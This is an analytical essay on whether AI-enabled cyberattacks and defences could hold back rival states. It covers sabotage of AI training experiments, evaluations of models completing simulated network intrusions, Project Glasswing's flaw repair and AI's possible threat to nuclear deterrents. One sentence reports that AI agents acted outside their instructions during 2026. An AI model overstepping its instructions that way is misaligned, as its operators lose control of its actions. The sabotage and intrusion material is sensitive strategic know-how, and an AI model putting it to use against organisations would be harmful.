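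AI developers also depend on calculations they can't check by hand. Researchers test changes on a small model and use the ones that improve results in the next large training run. Suppose ten of a company's experiments each month reveal a real improvement, and a saboteur makes five of them look worthless. Every chip still works and every run finishes, but the company's methods improve at half their former pace. The engineers could replace burnt-out chips, but they would have no reason to retry ideas they believed had failed.

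Ordinary faults would help hide the sabotage. In its first technical report on Gemini (2023), Google said it expected hardware errors that silently corrupt calculations to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, most of them due to hardware. Engineers who deal with faults this often would probably suspect a bad chip long before a foreign government.

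Dealing with these same faults has also made developers good at recovering. Meta's system saved its progress regularly and restarted from the last good copy, so the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful work. An attacker who only interrupted training would add to a problem the company already handled every day.

AI developers have another protection that Iran's engineers lacked, if Albright is right that Iran had no physical tests to compare with its simulations. An AI company can test its finished model, so it would soon notice sabotage that ruined the model. Sabotage that made the company reject good ideas would be harder to notice, because the model would still work and the company couldn't compare it with the better one it would otherwise have built.

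SentinelOne says that repeating the calculations on a separate system would have defeated fast16. Its developers therefore made it spread to other computers on the same network, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on one of them would get the same wrong answer.

A careful company could catch a large sabotage campaign quite cheaply by repeating a few small experiments, although repeating a huge training run would be very expensive. Suppose a saboteur has falsified 100 results, and the company repeats a random 5% of all its experiments on isolated machines that would reveal the errors. The chance that it misses all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A saboteur who falsified only ten results would have about a 60% chance of escaping detection, but would have to know which ten mattered.

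### What the new models can do

Fast16's makers had to understand the simulation software, the habits of its users and the physics of the explosion. Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise and human effort required "massive". AI could supply some of that skill, and recent models have become much better at breaking into computers.

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

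The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. After Mythos appeared, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded in their software rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But they had also started spending much more on the search, partly because Anthropic was giving away access to the model for this purpose. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

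The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that many other programs use, had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos examined it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A rival that had checked its most important systems this thoroughly might leave an attacker few new ways in, though most software is checked far less.

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole network. AISI therefore tests models on longer attacks, including the 32-step attack that Chinese open-weight models later attempted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos became the first model to finish this attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

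AISI's other simulation is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. In April, Mythos got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's May results, in which a newer version of Mythos finished both simulations.

| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | GPT-5.5 |
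|---|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system, 7 steps | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The difference between the two versions also explains a disagreement over whether Mythos was exceptional. Some sceptics had been comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version, and Epoch AI found that those two were about level. The version Anthropic gave to outside companies was much stronger.

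Small improvements in the reliability of each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If we assume for simplicity that each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance of success, completing three attempts in ten implies a chance of about 96.3% per step, and completing six in ten implies about 98.4%. An increase of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks, although ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely.

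Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

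In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On a benchmark that requires models to complete whole operations, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

A state that once had to find and train more hackers could also get some of this performance by paying for more computing time. AISI let each attempt on its simulated networks use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

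### What the tests leave out

The models in AISI's simulations started with access to the network and, as in the later tests of open-weight models, faced no defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had got it inside. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

Defenders could greatly lower a model's chance of completing all 32 steps. If they had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, it would get through all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³²). A model that finished 60% of its attempts in an undefended network would then finish about 12% in a defended one. Each failure would also warn the defenders, whereas a model in the simulation could start afresh ten times without alerting the target.

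An attacker might still do better than this calculation suggests. AISI didn't reward the models for being quiet, so their noisy behaviour may be weak evidence of how well they could hide. Many real defenders are also slow to respond to alarms. AISI plans to add monitoring and live responses to its simulations, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

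Even a perfect score would not show whether a cyberattack could hold back a rival. The simulation ends when the model has taken over the network. The delay to a rival's programme begins only then, and its length depends on what the attacker damages and how fast the rival can repair it. Stuxnet's developers learned some of this by testing their sabotage on real equipment. They also used a human agent to get the virus into Iran, and it's hard to see how a hacking model could have replaced him.

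The tests also don't measure the specialised knowledge that made fast16 possible. A model that can take over a company's network might lack the expertise to pick out which of the company's thousands of experiments are worth falsifying. It might be able to work that out from the researchers' files, since AI is well suited to reading huge numbers of documents, but nobody has published a test of that kind of sabotage.

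### How much delay could repeated attacks cause?

Suppose a state tries to sabotage a rival's AI programme twice a year. Half the attempts succeed, and each success costs the rival two months. The average delay in months per year is

n × p × d = 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2

where n is the number of attempts a year, p the chance that each succeeds and d the months lost after each success.

If cyberattacks reduce a rival's output to ten months' work a year, and its capability would otherwise double every four months, it ends the first year with about 71% of the capability it would have had. This would be a real constraint, but the programme would still have made far more progress than it lost.

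The result also depends a good deal on luck. Both attempts fail in one year out of four. Over three years the rival loses six months on average, but a government that plans on that delay has about a one-in-three chance of getting four months or less.

To halt the programme, the attacks would have to delay it by twelve months every year. This would take twelve attempts a year if the other numbers stayed the same. With only two attempts a year, each success would have to set the rival back a full year. Twelve attempts might not be enough in practice, because some would succeed while the rival was still repairing earlier damage, and the rival could do both repairs at once. The attacks would also have to continue for as long as the attacker wanted the halt to last.

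AI could plausibly make twelve attempts feasible. But the rival can respond, most simply by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach and separating its important computers from other networks.

| What happens | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Months lost per success | Months lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional attacks, no preparation | 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| AI makes frequent attacks possible | 12 | 50% | 2 | 12 |
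| The rival restores its work from backups | 12 | 50% | 0.5 | 3 |
| The rival isolates its computers | 12 | 20% | 2 | 4.8 |
| The rival does both | 12 | 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With these invented figures, twelve attacks a year on a prepared rival achieve less than two attacks a year on an unprepared one. More attacks help only if the rival's defences and repairs improve much less than the number of attacks increases.

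The Danish shipping company Maersk's recovery from a 2017 cyberattack shows how quickly an organisation can rebuild. Russian hackers had released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Maersk was also lucky, because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana, which held the only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network. An AI developer could deliberately keep such a copy offline.

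Backups can't replace destroyed chips, and a Chinese developer under American export controls might wait a long time for new ones. If only 20% of attempts succeed but each success sets the rival back six months, two attempts a year would delay it by 2.4 months on average. That is a longer delay than in the first example, even though the rival is better defended. Destroying scarce hardware is therefore one of the few ways occasional attacks could still matter against a prepared rival, though it would be much harder to pass off as an accident.

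Isolation can also slow a programme, because engineers on a separated network can't easily use outside software, rent extra computers or share work with colleagues elsewhere. If these precautions slowed the programme by 5%, the rival would lose 0.6 months a year even if nobody attacked it. Fear of sabotage can slow work too. According to Zero Day, after Stuxnet was discovered, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. An AI developer that treated every failed experiment as a possible attack would work more slowly, though it would also be more likely to find a real one.

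### Do the effects last?

People who expect AI to bring a step change in state power can accept that most cyberattacks have only temporary effects, because a state with enough skilled labour could attack again before its rival recovered (the second case in the table). Stuxnet took two years to prepare and needed some of the best specialists available. If AI could do most of that work in weeks, a state could keep many operations ready at once and look for a new way in as soon as the rival closed an old one.

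AI would most obviously make cyberattacks faster, but speed alone may not be enough to hold back a rival. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that attackers face trade-offs between speed, the intensity of the effects and control over them. Stuxnet's makers had tight control over what it did inside the plant, but they worked slowly and kept the damage small. NotPetya did enormous damage, though much of it was to companies far outside Ukraine. AI might also loosen these trade-offs by letting attackers test an operation thousands of times on a copy of the target's network, but they would first need an accurate copy.

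Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine give some idea of how long the disruption lasts when an opponent expects such attacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In February 2022, just as its invasion began, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, which disrupted Ukrainian military communications. But Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

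These cases are weaker evidence about attacks on research programmes. An invading army needs the power to fail on a particular morning, so the operation is worthless to it if the attackers lose access the night before. A government trying to slow a rival's AI work can usually wait for the next opportunity. Grid operators could also go out and close the switches by hand, but an AI developer has no manual substitute for a training run.

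Waiting is also risky, because access doesn't last. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets (2018) describes cyber weapons as transitory because they become less able to do harm as defenders repair flaws and change their systems. The makers of fast16 kept their tool effective for a while by adapting it each time the engineers changed software. An AI system might do the same for hundreds of targets, but it would have to keep checking all of them unnoticed, and each check would give the defenders another chance to find it.

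AI may also shorten the time sabotage stays hidden. Someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to a public malware database in 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found it two years later, but according to Zero Day he and a colleague couldn't work out its purpose until they used AI. By then the tool was about 20 years old. An AI company under attack today could use similar methods immediately, and its own models might be nearly as good at finding the sabotage as the attacker's are at hiding it.

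The case for a step change is therefore strongest against a rival that has good AI researchers but careless security. Epoch AI expects that if capabilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Until they did, a state with such a model could steal, falsify or destroy a great deal. But the first serious attack would give the rival a strong reason to spend more on security, so the attacker could not count on its early success rate lasting.

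An attacker would also have to keep control of a covert campaign for years. AI agents acted outside their instructions during 2026, which makes it harder to ensure that an operation stays limited and deniable. If an agent sent to slow a training run also shut down a hospital, the rival's government might respond far more forcefully than it would to losing a few months of research.

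## Can a defensive capability constrain a rival?

A government can also constrain a rival by using its AI's hacking skill to secure its own networks. Suppose country B has spent years preparing to shut down country A's ports if the two ever fight over an island. If A uses an AI system to find and repair the flaws that B's hackers were counting on, B loses a way of putting pressure on A, without A acting inside B or B agreeing to anything.

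A's repairs work whether or not B knows about them. If B learns of them, it may drop the plan, which is deterrence by denial. If B doesn't learn of them, it will try and fail. A can also boast about its security in general terms without weakening it, whereas a state that reveals a secret cyberweapon may lose the ability to use it.

But defence doesn't slow B's own AI development, because B keeps its chips, power stations and engineers. At most, A's defences stop B from catching up by stealing A's models. Defence is therefore much less useful to a government that fears what B will build than to one that fears theft or sabotage.

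### Project Glasswing

The largest public attempt to use an AI hacking capability for defence began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later completed AISI's simulated attacks, to the general public. It gave the model first to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

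Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have models as good at hacking, and that some might not be careful with them, so defenders needed a head start. It favoured organisations whose products many others depend on. Linux runs most of the world's servers, for example, so one repair to it can protect every server whose owner installs the update. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

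By 22 May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of these figures because Anthropic withholds details that would help attackers exploit flaws before they are repaired.

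### From discovery to repair

Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software more closely. Anyone can read the code, and volunteers maintain many of the programs. Anthropic scans them itself and publishes running totals. The table's June figures come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and its November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

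| | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share repaired doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a repair tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Most of the possible flaws haven't reached a maintainer. An outside security firm normally has to reproduce each one first, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. The maintainer must then design and release a repair, and every user must install it. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

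The 12% probably understates the share of real flaws that have been repaired, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and some were false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the first 34 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

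Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, thinks the project has disappointed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 repairs, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, attributes the gap between his count and the total of 629 to different counting methods. Garrity counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while the total includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair. That total was 421 in September, when Garrity examined the data for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it rose by 208 in about two months. Over the same period, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, far more than were repaired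 by either count.

Garrity's evidence on severity is harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also points out that attackers are known to have used just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he credits to Anthropic. The rest may have been of little use to attackers, or some may have been repaired before attackers could use them. Some may also have been used without anyone noticing, since spy agencies try to hide such attacks.

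Publishing a software fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. If nobody else knew of a flaw until its fix was published, an electricity company that takes three months to install the fix is less safe during those months than it was before.

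Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster than volunteers. Customers of an Anthropic scanning product repaired over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. This matters for competition between states because an AI developer controls much of its own software and has a strong incentive to repair it. But the electricity company that supplies its data centre may be running control equipment that nobody has updated for years.

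### The cost of repairing what you could have used

A state that repairs widely used software also gives up some of its own ways of attacking. China and the United States run much of the same software, so a flaw that would let Chinese hackers into an American data centre may also let American hackers into a Chinese one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) mentions that Stuxnet relied on four zero-days in Windows. If something like Project Glasswing had found those flaws first and they had been fixed, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz would have been safer, and so would other computers running Windows.

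A government that both attacks and defends therefore has a conflict of interest. Its hackers want to keep a newly found flaw secret, while the officials who protect its hospitals and power grid want the maker to fix it. Secrecy can cause serious harm if a tool that exploits the flaw leaks. NotPetya, the Russian malware that crippled Maersk, spread partly by using a Windows attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

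Whether a government should keep a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely a rival is to find it too. Suppose the flaw is worth 10 to the government's hackers, but the country would lose 40 if a rival found and used it. Keeping it secret makes sense only if the chance of that is below 25%.

The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers had seldom found the flaws that defenders found, and a later RAND study gave him some support. If he is right, stockpiling flaws is fairly safe, and repairing them does little to constrain a rival, who mostly relies on other flaws.

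AI might change this, because similar models that search the same code may well find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's list rose from two to 1,670, by VulnCheck's count. Maintainers had also repaired 18 of the flaws in the September list before Anthropic told them. Some of the increase in duplicates may come from late record-keeping, or from Anthropic's models reporting one flaw twice. But if the overlap between searchers is growing, a secret stockpile becomes riskier to keep, and each repair is more likely to remove a flaw the rival holds.

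Governments also have less control than they used to over whether a flaw is repaired or kept secret. Anthropic has discussed the offensive and defensive uses of Mythos with US officials, but roughly 200 organisations have had access to the model. Many of them will repair whatever flaws they find, so an agency can't keep a flaw secret if a company such as Microsoft also finds it.

### Who gains as both sides improve?

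*An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (RAND, 2025) predicts that AI will greatly reduce the number of flaws in software. Mozilla has gone further, arguing that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. On this view, the number of flaws is finite, and attackers have done well because finding them took rare skill and defenders couldn't look everywhere, a limit that AI removes.

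Sceptics reply that an attacker needs only one flaw. If a rival knows of ten and defenders repair 90% of all flaws, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Defenders would have to repair 99% to reduce that chance to about 10%. Some attacks don't need an accidental flaw. The Atlantic Council describes malicious packages that copied themselves through public code libraries in September 2025 and June 2026. It thinks efforts to secure open-source software by finding flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether the projects can respond.

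Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a way for both sides to be right at different times. They ask what happens when attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, the attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. With N flaws in total, and effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N

where A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, neither of them more than N. The attacker finds A flaws, and the fraction (N − D)/N is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them.

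Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a system with ten flaws. If each finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, or flaws the defender has missed. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the defender has missed only one, and the expected number falls back to 0.9. At ten each, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender is still missing many flaws, but helps the defender later, when few are left to miss. Similarly, an army can walk round a half-built wall, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first.

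The model simplifies heavily by assuming that nobody adds new flaws and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that their result still holds if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and that this overlap helps the defender. They expect defence to win clearly in the long run only if defenders find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

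The model also assumes that a flaw is fixed as soon as the defender finds it, and Project Glasswing suggests that this is the assumption to worry about. The last column of the next table shows the results if the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Attacker's zero-days if the defender repairs all it finds | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender repairs half |
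|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If half or fewer of the flaws found are repaired, the attacker keeps gaining until both sides have found everything. Maintainers have so far repaired 12% of reported open-source flaws, though that share will probably rise as they work through reports that are only weeks old. AI can also write repairs, and many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos for that. Still, the result suggests that a government interested in defence should now spend its next dollar on repairing flaws and installing updates rather than on finding more flaws.

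A defender's head start in AI still helps after the attacker catches up, because the defender's repairs remain in place. If the defender has found eight of the ten flaws and the attacker only two, the attacker can expect 0.4 zero-days. If the attacker then gets an equally good model and also finds eight, it can still expect only 1.6. The benefits of an attacker's lead do not last as long. The defender has this advantage only in old code, because the search for flaws starts again with every new program.

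The balance is likely to differ from one target to the next. AI developers and large software companies, which control their own code and can update it in days, seem likely to pass the turning point first. Hospitals, ports and power stations may not pass it for years, and these are the targets a government would attack to put pressure on another.

### Riding out the transition

A state that can't close every gap in its cyber defenses can still prepare to withstand the attacks that get through. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look to AI for cyber resilience, among other things. This advice makes most sense if some attacks will continue to succeed.

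Frelinger and Mueller, who also worked on that study, call their national strategy of resilience AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster before AGI arrives, whichever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or to slow anyone down. Its inspiration was the Cold War, when nuclear forces able to survive a first attack steadied the rivalry by making such an attack pointless.

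Resilience in this sense might mean spare transformers for the power grid, copies of important models at several sites, and military units that can fight on when their networks fail. Backups and isolation can remove most of the delay caused by repeated cyberattacks, as the invented figures suggested. These measures are useful whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty, and they don't require Washington to know how far Chinese developers have got.

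AGI Rideout depends on a state being able to survive its rival's attacks. Backups would help little if the first state to build AGI could paralyse its rivals within hours, so the strategy relies on first-mover advantages being smaller or slower than believers in superweapons expect. It also depends on timing, because a countermeasure to a new weapon takes time to design and deploy, and a state that has chosen not to race may have less warning of what it must counter.

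Even if everything works, AGI Rideout removes some of the rewards of aggression but leaves the rival free to build whatever AI it likes. It would therefore do little to reduce the risk that somebody, in any country, loses control of a powerful system. A rival that found American data centres too well protected might instead target an ally's ports, or American towns whose water companies couldn't afford spare equipment.

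### When a shield looks like a threat

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary of his account, the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because states then have more reason to fear one another and to strike first. Better defences should ease the dilemma, and they probably do if both sides have them.

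Defensive capabilities can endanger a rival when only one side has them. Suppose A would gain 50 by attacking B's power grid, but would lose 80 if B successfully replied in kind. If the reply has an 80% chance of working, A's expected loss is 64, so it does not attack. A then repairs its own networks until B's reply has only a 20% chance of working. A's expected loss falls to 16, and the attack becomes worth making. A may not have intended this when it made the repairs, but B is in greater danger than before and can make the same calculation.

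B has another reason to be suspicious if the defensive tool is an AI model that finds flaws. A can use the model to find flaws to repair at home or to attack abroad, and B can't see which A is doing. Project Glasswing's launch announcement was about defence, but it also said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether that lead was meant only for defence.

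Sharing the repairs can calm some of these fears. When Anthropic's partners fix Linux, Chinese companies can install the same update, which protects both countries and limits the harm each can do to the other. A state can't share the protection of its own military networks or power stations in this way, and those defences would most affect its willingness to attack.

The transition to better defences is also dangerous. If B learns that A will close most of its weak points within a year, B's hackers have a reason to use their access now, before it disappears. Better defences may also make matters worse at first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can then keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage,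 because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war they fight is a large one. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and less destructive. If the model carries over to cyberspace, two states whose networks are highly vulnerable today could pass through a period of moderate offensive advantage before they become secure.

The retaliation that a cyber defence blocks is usually a blackout or a theft, which a government might choose to tolerate. The same reasoning is much more frightening when applied to missile defence and nuclear retaliation.

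## Could AI cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

As long as country B can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, country A has to limit its demands, even if it is far ahead in money, armies or hacking. An AI capability that removed B's ability to retaliate would be worth more to A than any other, but it would also be the hardest to build.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about this question for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. North Korea, which according to DW may have only about 60 assembled warheads, resists the United States and South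 Korea, whose combined economies are about a thousand times larger than its own.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose A and B would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A values ending B's AI programme at 50, and B values keeping it at 200. B would accept up to a 20% risk of war (200/1,000) rather than give in, while A would accept only 5%, so A is likely to back down first. But if A could cut its loss in a war to 100, it would accept a risk of up to 50%, and B would be the one under pressure to back down.

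A could reduce its losses by destroying B's weapons before B launches them, by keeping B's leaders from giving the order, or by shooting the missiles down.

### Finding submarines and launchers

A counterforce attack targets a rival's weapons rather than its cities. States have traditionally protected their nuclear forces from such attacks by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding and moving weapons, and having a lot of them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining these protections. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. At today's rate, firing one such warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about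 two if the failures were independent.

B's silo-based missiles are therefore no longer safe unless B launches them before the attack arrives. B's other main protection is to hide missiles on submarines or on trucks that move between hiding places.

AI could help most directly with finding the truck-mounted launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and Chinese parades have supplied plenty of pictures for training a system to recognize the launchers. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified studies, the attacker finds roughly where a launcher is and bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. The attacker needs fewer warheads if that area is smaller.

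If a launcher can drive in any direction, the area in which it could be is

π(vt)²

where v is its speed and t the time since the attacker last saw it. At 60 km an hour, the area is about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes and 2,830 after thirty. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so these figures are too high, but the square matters. An AI system that reduced the delay from thirty minutes to ten would shrink the search area to a ninth.

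B can use the same formula. Driving its launchers twice as fast makes the search area four times as large, and doesn't require advanced AI. B can also hang netting over roads, park in tunnels and build decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis it could attack A's satellites, though that would be much more provocative. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but a nuclear attacker would have to find nearly every launcher at about the same time.

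Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on low-frequency sound, but the ocean distorts it and noise from ships and waves drowns it out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI might pick out a faint pattern by combining sonar with readings of magnetic disturbances and the small wakes submarines leave on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also describes large constellations of satellites that would look for wakes with radar, and others that would use light to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

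*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, raises a more general version of this worry. In its example, AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030, so the next decade brings a century's worth of advances. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

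The example is not a prediction, and Pruet and colleagues stress how uncertain the technology is. Exploiting a scientific advance would require a huge number of working sensors, many of them in waters where B could sabotage them. Faster science could also help B build quieter submarines.

B's cheapest counter at sea is probably to play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also keep its real submarines near its own coast, where its navy can protect them. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that AI could improve the decoys by letting underwater drones adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine.

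Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was better at this than people commonly acknowledge, but says this was partly because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He doesn't think the advantage was ever enough for a disarming strike. American submarines have direct access to two oceans. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for calling American submarines vulnerable. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Lieber and Press also expect the most powerful countries to keep their forces safe while weaker ones struggle to do so.

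Tracking most of the submarines would not be enough. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If A had a 90% chance of locating each of five submarines, its chance of locating all five would be 59%.

### Disabling command and communications

Instead of finding all of B's weapons, A might stop B's leaders from using them. Nuclear command and control covers the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the places where leaders decide what to do, and the links that carry their orders. Lalwani estimates that the American network has more than 150 separate systems, while the Modern War Institute estimates more than 250.

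The effects of cyberattacks on an AI programme usually wear off, which is a weakness, but even a brief disruption of B's nuclear forces could be enough to stop B from launching its missiles in time. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time B's sensors must detect the attack, its leaders must judge the warning and send launch codes, and its missiles must get clear of their silos. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a serious delay at any of these steps could leave the missiles in the ground when A's warheads arrive. Missiles launched from submarines near B's coast could cut the flight to less than ten minutes, and Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to take in the news and respond.

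For this reason Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, although he thinks it would only gain time for other attacks. Hackers can't reach some parts of a command system, and a bunker 700 metres underground could survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear warhead. Nuclear states also use several networks with different software and radio frequencies, and some equipment that isn't digital.

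A hidden intruder inside B's nuclear networks would also endanger A, because B might find it and conclude that an attack was about to begin. A couldn't rehearse on the real network for the same reason, and a copy would be only as accurate as A's knowledge of some of B's best-kept secrets.

B can make a broken communications link matter less by giving instructions in advance. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions for the commander if Britain has been destroyed. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the loss of the country's leaders. Pimpale describes it as passing authority to people in a bunker, who then decide whether to launch, though some descriptions make it sound fully automatic. Under either country's arrangement, missiles could still be launched after the capital goes silent.

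### Intercepting the missiles

A missile shield would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. It must detect a launch, track objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit them, all within half an hour. AI could speed up the calculations and help identify decoys more accurately. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

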